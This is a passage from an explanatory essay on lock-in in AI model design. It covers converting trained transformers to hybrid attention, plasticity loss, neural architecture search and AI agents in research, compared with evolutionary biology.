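MiniMax tried a larger change. It took a trained full-attention model and continued training it as a hybrid with sliding windows. In one version some layers used windows and others used full attention, and in another each layer mixed the two. Sun reports that both versions got noticeably worse as texts grew longer, though he gives no scores.

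He blames attention heads that learn long-range patterns early in training. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and uses what followed it, and a retrieval head fetches a relevant item from far back in the text. He writes that continued training "can hardly adjust those patterns afterwards". Engineers could keep full attention for the heads that need it, but he thinks it is nearly impossible for people to identify all of them.

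Zhipu published a similar test in *GLM-5* (2026). Its engineers took a model with 9 billion parameters and limited half of its 40 layers to windows of 4,096 tokens. They tested it on RULER, which measures how well a model finds and combines information in long texts, at a length of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before further training | After 190 billion more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 75.3 | not applicable |
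| Windows in every second layer | 6.5 | 44.9 |
| Windows in half the layers, chosen by search | 54.0 | 69.6 |

Further training repaired much of the damage but left the evenly spaced version 30 points behind the original. Choosing the layers by search reduced the gap to less than 6 points. This supports Sun's explanation and suggests that an automatic search can get around the problem by finding important layers that people would miss.

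### Conversions that worked

Conversions to sparse attention have gone better. A sparse layer can still attend to any earlier token, so the old long-range patterns can keep working, whereas windowed attention cuts them off.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to an already trained model. Its engineers first froze the model and trained only the index that selects tokens, on 2.1 billion tokens. They then trained the whole model, including the index, on 943.7 billion more, and found no substantial loss in performance on short or long texts. Zhipu used the same method for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, and needed only 20 billion tokens for the second stage. On four long-text tests, the converted model gained 6.3 points on one, lost 3.3 on another and changed little on the other two.

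Fixed-state layers, which cannot look up individual tokens, are harder to fit into a trained transformer. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, complain that the knowledge in today's large models is in practice "locked to their architecture". They work at Amazon, and their method for unlocking it has four steps:

1. Limit one attention layer at a time to a window of 2,048 tokens and measure how much the model suffers. Keep full attention in the layers where it suffers most.
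2. Replace the other layers with fixed-state ones, and copy the old query, key and value weights into them.
3. Train the model so that its new layers reproduce the outputs of the old ones.
4. Train the whole model on ordinary next-token prediction.

Researchers turned Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters into hybrids by replacing half of their attention layers. Converting the smaller model took fewer than 150 billion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the original training. The larger hybrid scored 3.8 points higher on average than the original on reasoning tests, but a transformer that received the same extra training did about as well, so the gain came from the training. The new design needed about half as much memory and generated text up to 2.3 times as fast.

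With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the hybrid took 32% longer than the transformer to produce its first token, but it was faster by the time prompts reached 128,000 tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the delay on shorter prompts partly to the years engineers have spent on fast kernels for attention. They have not tested the method on models with more than 32 billion parameters.

Testing layers one at a time can miss the ways they depend on each other. Two layers may do the same job, for example, so that a model can lose either but not both. There are also many combinations to choose from, with about 1.2 million ways to keep 7 layers out of 28. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses all the layers together. It gives each layer both a full-attention version and a linear one, with a gate that sets the mixture. It then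 freezes everything except the gates and trains them on finding passwords hidden in long texts. Training rewards matching the original model and penalises the use of full attention. The layers whose gates stay most open keep full attention, and the hybrid then learns from the original model by distillation.

Lan and colleagues kept full attention in a quarter of the layers and averaged the scores on three tests of recall. Choosing the layers took 20 million tokens and about two hours on one GPU, while an earlier search method needed about 2,560 GPU hours.

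| Qwen3 model | Original | Hybrid with evenly spaced full attention | Hybrid with selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 68.9 | 51.1 to 53.9 | 60.1 to 62.1 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.9 | 58.1 to 62.1 | 67.7 to 70.2 |

The ranges cover three kinds of linear layer. With selected layers, the larger model kept its recall, while the smaller one's fell by 7 to 9 points. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive for a company with a large model to convert.

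### Inside one training run and across an industry

Path dependence in machine learning can mean two things. Within a single training run, the finished weights depend on the order in which the network learned things and engineers changed it. Across the industry, the designs companies choose depend on what others adopted earlier, through chips, kernels and years of tuning.

Lai and colleagues give an example of path dependence within a training run. They compared a MiniMax model trained with sparse attention from the start with one converted from full attention after 2.6 trillion tokens and then trained on 400 billion more. Both models finished with the same design and the same number of training tokens. The model that used sparse attention from the start scored higher on 24 of 30 benchmarks, including school mathematics (77.7 to 73.7) and video understanding (37.6 to 25.8). The converted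 model performed about as well as one that kept full attention throughout, scoring higher on 14 benchmarks and lower on 15. Each kind of model was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, the converted model seems to have kept its old abilities but gained only some of the new design's potential benefits.

A company can end this kind of path dependence by training a new model from random weights, but the industry's kind would remain because the new model would run on the same chips and kernels. Path dependence inside training runs can also strengthen the industry's habits. If a trained transformer is easy to convert to sparse attention and hard to convert to anything else, companies that own one have a reason to stay close to full attention. Companies have still built hybrids. To Upstage's knowledge, every recent large hybrid before its own started from random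 weights, so several companies chose to pay to train from scratch.

### Networks that stop learning well

A company that keeps training the same weights may also run into loss of plasticity, in which a long-trained network becomes less able to learn new things. This is different from forgetting old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long series of changing tasks in image recognition and reinforcement learning. With standard methods, the networks learned less and less well until they did no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers.

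Their networks were not language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same effect in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, one language after another, then began another round with fresh text. After every round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

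The early rounds helped the larger models, because training on other languages partly prepares a model for Vietnamese. Eventually every model learned Vietnamese more slowly. The smallest began to get worse after the first round, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than in proportion to size. Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so abrupt changes of task cannot be the only cause.

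The trend predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. This agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models with 1 billion parameters became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent sign of it. For 100 billion parameters, the trend gives about 80 trillion tokens, almost three times what Zhipu used for GLM-5. If the trend holds at that size, today's largest models are not yet affected, but a model with 100 billion parameters is 300 times larger than any in the experiment.

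Nobody knows what causes the decline in plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found units that were almost inactive, weights that had grown larger, and attention heads that spread their attention over nearly all tokens or concentrated it on a few, but none of these signs tracked the decline in every model. Dohare's group had already proposed periodically resetting the least active units as a remedy. Others add noise to the weights, or pull them more strongly towards zero, which preserves plasticity but raises the error in pretraining. Resetting all the weights is too drastic for a language model. In the experiments in *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a compromise between keeping weights and resetting them, a fully reset model could not outperform the one it replaced.

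### The price of a fresh start

Developers can discard as many of an old model's weights as they like when they build a new one, whereas an animal cannot discard any of the genome it receives from its parents. Upstage discarded almost all of the old weights. But models can also inherit more than animals do, because a new model can receive what the old one learned, while children are not born with their parents' memories.

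Zhipu converted GLM-5 to sparse attention partly to avoid what *GLM-5* calls the "astronomical" cost of training from scratch. The original training took 28.5 trillion tokens, with 40 billion parameters active for each. By the same rules of thumb as for MiniMax's test runs, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 6 million chip hours. It would cost about $12 million at the $2 an hour that *DeepSeek-V3.2* assumes, and take 25 days on 10,000 chips. The estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments and later stages of training, but a large AI company can afford to discard a model of this size if it expects a better one.

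By the same arithmetic, training the smaller Qwen3 model again would cost about $3 million, while the conversion by Chattopadhyay and colleagues would cost about $12,000. Conversion therefore lets researchers with small budgets, such as those in university laboratories, try fixed-state layers in models of useful size, as long as their design is close enough to a transformer to reuse its weights.

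## AI systems that search for new designs

Whether a team converts an old model or trains a new one from random weights, it has to decide which designs to try. In neural architecture search, a program makes most of those decisions. It needs a set of building blocks, a way to propose candidates, a way to test each candidate with little compute, and a rule for choosing which ones to build on.

### How a search works

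*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a better version of the original transformer, which its inventors had tested on translation. Each candidate design had 14 building blocks. Each block took two inputs, passed each one through a layer such as attention or a convolution, and combined the results. Eleven settings described each block, and two more controlled how often the blocks were repeated, for 156 settings in all. These settings allowed about 7 × 10^115 designs before So and colleagues ruled some out.

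The search imitated evolution. It kept a population of 100 designs, drew 30 at random, and made the best one a parent. To make a child, it copied the parent's settings, giving each a 2.5% chance of changing, so the child differed from its parent in about four settings on average. After training and scoring the child, it drew another 30 designs and replaced the worst one with the child.

Fully training one design took ten hours on one of Google's TPU chips, so each candidate at first got only part of that. After the first few thousand candidates, a new one was trained further only if it beat the average score so far. In the main search, over 13,000 of 15,000 candidates failed this first test. The search used about 33,000 chip hours, compared with the 120,000 it would have used if every candidate had been given the longest run.

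The winner, the Evolved Transformer, added wide convolutions to the early part of the design and left the later part almost unchanged. On the English-to-German translation test, it beat the transformer by 0.7 points at 7 million parameters and by 0.2 at about 210 million. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000. It describes a method that costs about $1,250 a run and avoids training every candidate from scratch. That method did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

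### The limits set by the blocks and the starting point

The search could never produce a candidate with a kind of layer that was missing from the list of settings. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a search meant to remove this limit. Its candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as adding, taking a logarithm and multiplying matrices. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them.

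The larger space contained far more bad designs. Of random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The team therefore filled the starting population with copies of the transformer. A comparison of two searches, each of 6,000 candidates, showed that the 2019 search had also needed to start from the transformer. The scores are perplexities (e raised to the power of the average training penalty), so lower is better.

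| Starting population | Perplexity of the best design found |
|---|---|
| Copies of the transformer | 4.50 |
| Random designs | 5.23 |
| No search, just the transformer | 4.75 |

The search that began with random designs ended with something worse than the transformer that people had already designed by hand.

The Primer search tested about 25,000 programs, using an average of 1.1 chip hours each. Most of the gain came from two small changes. One squares the output of the feed-forward layer's non-linear function. The other adds a small convolution to the attention layer, so that each token's query, key and value are mixed with those of the two tokens before it. The search also produced changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some numbers by −1.12, and one that helped small models much more than large ones.

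At 537 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of Google's T5 design with 4.2 times less compute. In a fairer comparison, it needed half as much compute as a transformer that already had the best-known improvements of the time. When the team trained both designs at many sizes, error fell with compute at roughly the same rate. Like most hand-made improvements since 2017, Primer therefore saved a constant factor of compute but kept the transformer's scaling slope.

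The Primer search was also more limited than its list of operations suggests. Every candidate was a block that took in and returned vectors of the same size, and the search did not vary the training method. It could therefore only produce models made of stacked blocks and trained to predict the next token. If Llion Jones is right, this family of models may be a local optimum.

If a search system can combine only a narrow set of building blocks, it cannot produce some designs. A wider set makes those designs possible in principle, but so few of the combinations work that the search has to start from a known design, and it then tends to stay close to that design.

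### Language models that propose the changes

In newer systems, a language model proposes changes by writing code. The best known is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions for the task, supplies a first program, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
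2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs it, and only correct programs with high scores enter the database. The system also keeps some variety there so that the programs do not all become alike.

The 2019 search changed settings at random. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model's changes usually make sense because it was trained on a great deal of code, and it also uses advice from the person who set the task. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) calls the set of designs a model can reach "essentially unbounded" because the model can write any program.

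In practice, people and starting programs still narrow the search. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that language models are far more reliable at improving working code than at writing it from scratch, much as the Primer team found with random programs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* itself proposes a system that limits the search again. After a language model invents designs, the system divides a promising one into slots, lists several alternatives for each slot, and leaves the rest to a conventional search.

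People also choose the field in which an AI system searches. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system ran 1,773 experiments and discovered 105 designs, which the paper describes as better than any before. All 105 were forms of linear attention, because the researchers had set the system that problem.

In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) had agents read the literature, propose new designs for language models, review one another's proposals and write the code. The agents produced 1,162 designs, and the best of these beat GPT-2, Mamba-2 and others on six of nine benchmarks. To save money, the system trained many designs at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, stopping at 350 million. But the Mamba-2 hybrid in the Olmo experiments lost its lead only at a billion parameters,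 so stopping at 350 million can still lead to choosing the wrong design.

The simplest systems search one step at a time. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 makes a change to a transformer, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. It repeats this about a hundred times. The designer of the wooden aircraft followed the same rule and never got past the first design. Unlike that designer, the agent may recognize that one change requires another, as a new engine requires a metal frame, and make both at once. But it can't reach a better design if the score has to fall for several experiments first. It will also reject a design that learns slowly at first, even if that design would score higher after longer training.

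### What the searches mostly change

A higher score does not show whether a system found a new idea or adjusted an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 mathematical and programming tasks (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). They used a language model to sort every edit by type and compared its labels with a person's on a sample of 200.

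The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising the score, and edits that added an outside software library had 3.6 times the usual odds, though there were only 104 of those. The systems therefore mostly made the kinds of edit that were less likely to help.

The systems also often re-added code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines a system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier from the same program's ancestors, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The best program was usually only four to six edits away from the first one.

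Pelleriti and colleagues then took 15 half-finished programs from the mathematical tasks and used an ordinary optimiser to adjust only the numbers in them, making 24 attempts on each. In 13 cases this matched or beat the best score of the full run. Much of the later progress on these tasks was tuning that the optimiser could have done with much less computation.

These tasks did not involve designing neural networks, and none of the five language models is among the strongest now. Better models may waste less effort. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) suggests another remedy for a possible bottleneck, a shortage of good ideas. Its system searches the scientific literature before writing code, which worked better than evolving the code alone.

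The gains Google reports from using AlphaEvolve in its own business are improvements to things it already uses. Google DeepMind (2025) says the system made a matrix multiplication routine in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also suggested a change to a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and according to Google Cloud, better scheduling of tasks in its data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's size, but they don't change the models' design. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), calls it a "code superoptimization agent".

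### AI agents in AI research

MiniMax also uses its own models to develop new ones. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* summarises the company's account of M2.7, a later model in the M2 series. Once researchers have defined an experiment, the model reads the logs, works out why a measurement changed, fixes code and adjusts settings. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 does 30% to 50% of the daily work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In another experiment, M2.7 spent 100 rounds improving an internal programming tool without human help, and scores on the company's own evaluations rose by 30%.

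Raschka cautions that both figures are internal and that nobody outside MiniMax could reproduce them from what it published. He still finds them noteworthy because later models will train and run on the software that M2.7 improved. MiniMax's staff decided what to investigate, and the model did much of the work that followed. In the programming tool, it changed code and settings, which the systems in Pelleriti's study also concentrated on.

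*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an independent study, reports two case studies in which agents were given research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents can carry out experiments before they can reliably judge which ones are worth doing or what the results mean. Leaving a local optimum depends heavily on that judgement.

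### When rewriting gets cheaper

AI systems may loosen lock-in even if they never have an original idea, because they can do the tedious work of switching. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described using about 50 agent workflows to move 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Netscape's rewrite of its browser took about two years, though Netscape was also redesigning the program.

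This is one developer's account of his own project, and a port suits agents unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, so the agents can check their work against it. The sole owner of a single program also does not have to persuade anyone else to switch.

In the example of the shared file, if agents cut the work of converting each program from 2 days to 0.2, a company with a hundred programs would spend 40 days on the switch instead of 220. The switch would be worthwhile for companies with up to 200 programs, instead of 20.

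Some obstacles to a new model design are of this kind, notably the lack of fast kernels for unusual layers. According to Pelleriti and colleagues, kernel writing has become a particularly active area for evolutionary coding systems, because running time gives a clear score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* applies AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data, which are very different from the neural networks Google built its chips for.

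Agents can also tune standard kernels, as they did for Gemini, but engineers have already spent years on those, so there is probably less left to improve. AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's routine by 23%, whereas Barham and Isard measured an eightfold shortfall in a compiler-written kernel. If automatic tuning becomes easy for everyone, rival designs should benefit more than the transformer, though nobody seems to have measured this.

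Other barriers to switching hardly change. Agents cannot make a full-scale training run much cheaper by writing code faster, and internet providers would still have to wait for each other before moving to IPv6. New forms of dependence may also appear. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI systems take over software production, control of the models, data and testing environments behind it matters more. A company whose agents make it easy to replace an old programming language could still find it hard to change the supplier of those agents.

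### Mabrok's worry

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026), the engineer Mohamed Mabrok says AI could become "the most powerful mechanism of lock-in ever created" if people use it mainly to speed up present methods. He describes science as a search by small steps, in which researchers extend the methods they have and solve the next problem within reach. He argues that this search has probably stopped at a local optimum. Speeding up present methods makes them more productive, so a researcher who leaves them gives up more.

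Suppose a laboratory's current method produces 10 results a year. A better method would produce 15, but only after three years of development in which the laboratory produces no results.

| What AI speeds up | Results lost during development | Yearly gain afterwards | Years to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Only the present method, twofold | 60 | −5 | never |
| Both methods, twofold | 60 | 10 | 6 |
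| Both methods and the development, twofold | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The second row shows the outcome Mabrok fears. If AI helps both methods equally, the laboratory is no more locked in than before, and if it also speeds up development, switching becomes easier. Google's faster matrix multiplication belongs in the second row because a design that doesn't use matrix multiplication gains nothing from it. Automatic kernel writing and fast ports belong in the last row. Mabrok says that the overwhelming majority of AI work in science reinforces present methods, but he gives no count.

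He also argues that AI may not find a way out of the local optimum, because AI systems learn from what people have written, and he thinks almost all of that was written from inside it. He gives five reasons why AI might escape anyway.

He argues first that the record also contains abandoned ideas. His main example is the engineer Haithem Taha, who published a new theory of how wings produce lift in 2022. Taha based it on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of aviation could have used. An AI system could match many forgotten methods with current problems in this way. The literature-searching system offers some support, since it did better than evolving code alone. In AI design, though, people had already revived an older idea, the recurrent network, as Mamba.

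Published failures also show where present methods break down, but companies often publish little about designs that fail. Sun's account of MiniMax's hybrid was unusually open, yet even he gave no scores. The systems in Pelleriti's study also made poor use of their own failures, repeatedly restoring code they had deleted.

Mabrok's third reason is that AI systems have no careers to protect, no funding agency to please and no years of training in one method. This is true, but the Primer search was free of these constraints too, and it still had to start from the transformer because nearly four in five random programs failed. This kind of lock-in affects any searcher, because random designs rarely work.

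Fourth, he argues that AI can explore formal structures without the habits of thought that make some of them seem unnatural to people. He cites mathematical patterns that AI helped discover in 2021. Primer's squared function is a modest example from AI design. It is so simple that anyone could have tried it, but So and colleagues believed that nobody had shown it to be useful in transformers before.

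The last reason, which Mabrok calls the most speculative, is that AI could develop sciences from different starting points, such as a chemistry without bonds between atoms, and compare the results. The 2019 search did something similar on a very small scale when it began with random designs, and the designs it found did worse than the transformer. A language model could choose more promising starting points, but each, like Cowan's rival reactors, would need a great deal of development before it could be compared fairly.

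Mabrok's remedies include AI tools that look for common causes behind a field's failures and AI reviewers that question a proposal's basic assumptions. Searches for new model designs would also need to score designs differently. The Evolved Transformer and Primer searches, and the agent with its five-minute tests, all favored designs that did well on a small, fixed budget, so the hypothetical rival that wins only at large scale would have failed in all of them.

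## How far the contrast between evolution and design holds

Programs that search for new neural networks do better when they start from a design that already works, and natural lineages always start from one. In the argument that designed minds can escape the brain's limits, this starting point is a weakness, because a lineage that takes only small improving steps will stop at a local optimum. But biologists know of several ways lineages get past local optima.

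### Level ground between the hills

In the row of seven designs, C had only two neighbours, and both were worse. Real genes have many more, and one that is 1,000 letters long has 3,000, since each letter can change into any of the other three. Suppose C had a third neighbour, C′, that scored 6, the same as C, and that F, which scores 7, was one small change away from C′. A lineage could then move from C to C′ with no loss in score, climb to F and go on to G without entering the valley.

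In biology, a neutral network is a set of designs that do the same job and are linked by small changes. A lineage moves along such a network by chance rather than by selection. In a population of N organisms with one copy of the gene each, a new neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population. If each organism has a chance μ of producing one in a generation, the population produces an average of Nμ per generation, of which Nμ × 1/N = μ eventually spread to all of it. These changes therefore accumulate at the neutral mutation rate, whatever the population size.

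RNA, a relative of DNA, gives a simple example. An RNA molecule is a string of the letters G, C, A and U that folds up because G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. Suppose a fold depends on a G–C pair. If a mutation turns the G into an A, the pair breaks. But if the C first turns into a U, the G still pairs with it, and a second mutation can then turn the G into an A, making an A–U pair. The molecule keeps roughly the same shape throughout. Fontana's *The Topology of the Possible* uses RNA folding as a general model of heredity, because mutation changes the sequence while selection acts on the shape.

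### Circuits that drift

Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, looked for neutral networks in simulations of a type of chip that users can rewire. Most of their tests used circuits of 16 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and each circuit turned four input bits into four output bits. Each of the 16 possible inputs has a four-bit output, so there are 2^64, or about 10^19, possible functions. There are about 10^45 possible circuits, so on average about 10^26 circuits share each function.

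A list of 52 numbers describes each circuit, and a small change alters one of them. Raman and Wagner took 1,000 circuits with different functions and made 2,000 random changes to each, accepting only those that left its function intact. On average, about 98% of a circuit's numbers ended up different from their starting values, and in almost 80% of the circuits all 52 did.

As a circuit drifted, other functions came within one change of it. After only six changes, more than two-thirds of the functions one change away had not been one change away from the original circuit. Networks with different functions also lay close together. For a typical pair of functions, the closest circuits that Raman and Wagner found differed in about 10 of the 52 numbers, compared with about 44 for two random circuits.

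Their largest circuits had 36 gates, and they do not know whether the pattern holds for circuits with thousands or millions. They also did not rank the functions, so a drifting circuit may reach many new functions without reaching a better one. In *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability*, about 95% of random changes to one group of evolved circuits did not affect their performance. Circuits that had evolved with faulty parts improved more readily, so having many neutral changes does not by itself guarantee fast progress.

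Neutral networks weaken the claim that evolution stops at local optima, because a lineage can drift between designs that score equally well. On Kauffman and Levin's most rugged landscapes, every design has its own random score, so this drift is impossible. Counts of dead ends on these landscapes therefore probably exaggerate how often real lineages get stuck.

The giraffe's nerve shows that an available alternative may still not spread. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right-hand nerve runs almost straight to the larynx, because an artery that normally holds it down developed differently. Mammals can therefore grow a short nerve, at least on one side. Perhaps the benefit of a shorter nerve is too small to outweigh any harm from the abnormal artery, in which case selection would do little to remove the long route, even though it is wasteful.

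### Mixing and reusing parts

Sexual reproduction lets a lineage take larger steps than mutation does. Suppose two parents differ in ten genes and their child takes each gene from one or the other at random. There are 1,024 possible mixtures, and a typical child differs from each parent in about five genes. A random change of that size would usually do harm, but each of these genes has already worked in a living member of the species. *The virtue of innovation* (Kell and Lurie-Luke, 2015) compares mutation to incremental innovation and recombination to disruptive innovation. But recombination also breaks up good combinations, which is why so few individuals had the complete eye in Yudkowsky's imaginary example.

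Genes can also cross between species. Bacteria often acquire resistance to antibiotics from unrelated bacteria, and the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Such transfers work because nearly all organisms use the same genetic code. Wagner, Ortman and Maxfield (2016), in *From the primordial soup to self-driving cars*, describe DNA and proteins as standards like those in technology. Yudkowsky used the genetic code as an example of something evolution cannot reorganise, but this shared code also lets separate lineages share parts.

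Lineages also put old parts to new uses, as in Jacob's account of the lung. Biologists call this exaptation. Andreas Wagner's group simulated metabolic networks, the sets of chemical reactions that turn food into the substances a cell needs. A network that can sustain a cell on one food can often sustain it on others the cell has never encountered. According to The Scientist's *Q & A*, the results suggest that exaptations may outnumber adaptations several times over.

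A lineage cannot plan, but its evolutionary history can sometimes make it better at adapting to change. *Facilitated Variation* compared simulated circuits that evolved towards one fixed goal with others whose goal kept changing, with each new goal built from the same smaller tasks. The circuits with a fixed goal evolved no separate modules, while those with changing goals adapted more easily to new goals of the same kind. This adaptability substitutes for foresight only while new conditions resemble past ones.

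### The engineer as tinkerer

The argument's other premise is that engineers can leave local optima. Wagner and Rosen (2014), in *Spaces of the possible*, list nine features that biological and technological innovation share. Both involve trial and error and the transfer of information between separate lineages. In both, the same innovation often appears independently more than once, as backpropagation did, and long quiet periods separate bursts of change. They think a space of possible designs, which organisms and engineers both explore, can help explain these similarities.

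In *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (2017), the palaeontologist Douglas Erwin questions whether evolution searches a space of possibilities that exists in advance. In an interview, Nautilus' *Where Does Novelty Come From*, he cites grasses, whose spread made grazing animals possible, and says he doesn't think one equation can describe innovation in every field. Similarly, graphics chips made deep networks practical, so the best design for a neural network in 1990 depended on a product that nobody had yet built. Engineers, like evolving lineages, can't completely search a space that changes in this way.

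The historian George Basalla also treats technology as an evolutionary process. According to Brey's *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008), Basalla compares types of artifact to species, noting that new artifacts resemble earlier ones and that some survive while others disappear. But he thinks people vary and select artifacts on purpose, so the process resembles animal breeding more than natural selection. He adds that different types of artifact combine easily, while different species usually do not interbreed.

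According to *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the psychologist Ed Wasserman goes further, arguing that new behaviour can come from variation and its consequences alone, without foresight. This fits much of the work on neural networks, where designers try a change and keep it if the score improves, but not Whittle's jet engine, which he designed from theory.

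Patents give some idea of how often engineers do something entirely new. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) analysed American patents from 1790 to 2010, treating each invention as a combination of technologies. They found that inventors kept producing new combinations at a steady rate, while new basic technologies appeared much more slowly than before. This suggests that most inventors work with technologies that others have already developed.

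The differences between evolution and engineering are easier to judge one at a time.

| | Evolution | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Mostly one or a few mutations, with larger steps through recombination and gene transfer | Any size on paper, but mostly small, because larger changes need more tests |
| Foresight | None, though past environments can leave a lineage easier to adapt | Good where theory is strong, as for the turbojet; poor for large neural networks |
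| Must intermediates work? | Yes, each must survive and reproduce | No, if somebody will pay until the design is finished |
| Borrowing across lineages | Common among bacteria, rare among animals | Easy, unless secrecy, patents or incompatible parts prevent it |
| Return to abandoned designs | Difficult, because unused genes decay | Possible while records and skills survive |
| Cost of a restart | No lineage can do it | Anything from a sheet of paper to the equipment of a whole industry |

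Evolution and design differ most in whether intermediate versions must work. A company can train a hundred bad models and sell none of them, whereas every ancestor of a living animal reproduced. The difference in foresight varies the most between fields, and AI is one of the fields where engineers have the least foresight.

Engineers can also return to old designs more easily than evolution can. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose theory Brey also discusses, separates what a society knows from the techniques it uses. The knowledge can stay in books or in people's minds when nobody uses the technique, which is how designers could revive recurrent networks years after the transformer displaced them.

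### A new part that resets a technology

In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Casals, Eldredge and colleagues, including the biologists Ricard Solé and Stuart Kauffman, find tinkering, convergence and contingency in both technology and nature, but also examples of planned design with no equivalent in evolution. They think a single new, simple element can reset a technology's path, while organisms seldom replace an established solution.

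The transistor is a good example of such a reset. It replaced the vacuum tube in nearly all computers within about a decade. But IBM kept its old machine's logic when it switched to transistors, so the switch reset the components and made the logic harder to change. Attention likewise displaced recurrence, while designers kept backpropagation and training models to predict the next word.

Organisms occasionally replace an established part. Mitochondria inherited an essential bacterial enzyme for copying genes into RNA, but in most complex organisms, including people, they now use one that came from outside the cell and is related to the enzymes of viruses that infect bacteria. Such replacements are rare enough to support the group's view, while engineers make comparable ones at least once every few decades.

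### Whether lock-in has held AI back so far

Transformer models have kept improving, which is evidence against the view that their designers have reached a local optimum. Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for the same company's o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the latest score, 167, for a model from September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models and by about 16 a year between the last two.

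One interpretation is that lock-in does not yet limit the design of AI models. Each year's models are better than the last, several companies are competing, and if lock-in were holding them back, the gains should have started to shrink. The other is that past gains don't show how well a different design would have done. In Arthur's second example, a record of technology A alone would have looked good throughout, although B would have served A's adopters better.

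The second interpretation is logically right, but some missed designs would matter more than others. One way to compare them is by how long companies would need to make up the difference by spending more. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, making up for a missed design that needs k times less compute would take ln(k)/ln(4) years.

| Design that companies fail to adopt | Saving in compute | Delay |
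|---|---|---|
| One that needs 35% fewer tokens, like Olmo Hybrid, at the same cost per token | 1.5-fold | 4 months |
| One as useful as a tenfold saving | 10-fold | 20 months |
| The transformer, if everyone had kept the LSTM, at 2017 budgets | 77-fold | a little over 3 years |

The last row relies on an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues from very small models. Because the two designs have different scaling slopes, the delay would also have grown as budgets increased each year. If the field had kept the LSTM, scores would still have risen every year because companies would have kept buying more compute, and nobody would have known that they were three or four years behind.

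The index therefore rules out little more than a complete halt. It covers only what benchmarks test, and it can't show how much the transformer contributed, because OpenAI does not publish the full designs of the models that set the record. Some of the recent gains may have come from departures from the transformer that outsiders don't know about. The known alternatives, the hybrids, would save months, and companies have been adopting them. Any larger delay from lock-in would have to come from neglecting designs that nobody has yet developed far enough to measure.

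### The brain as evidence of a better design

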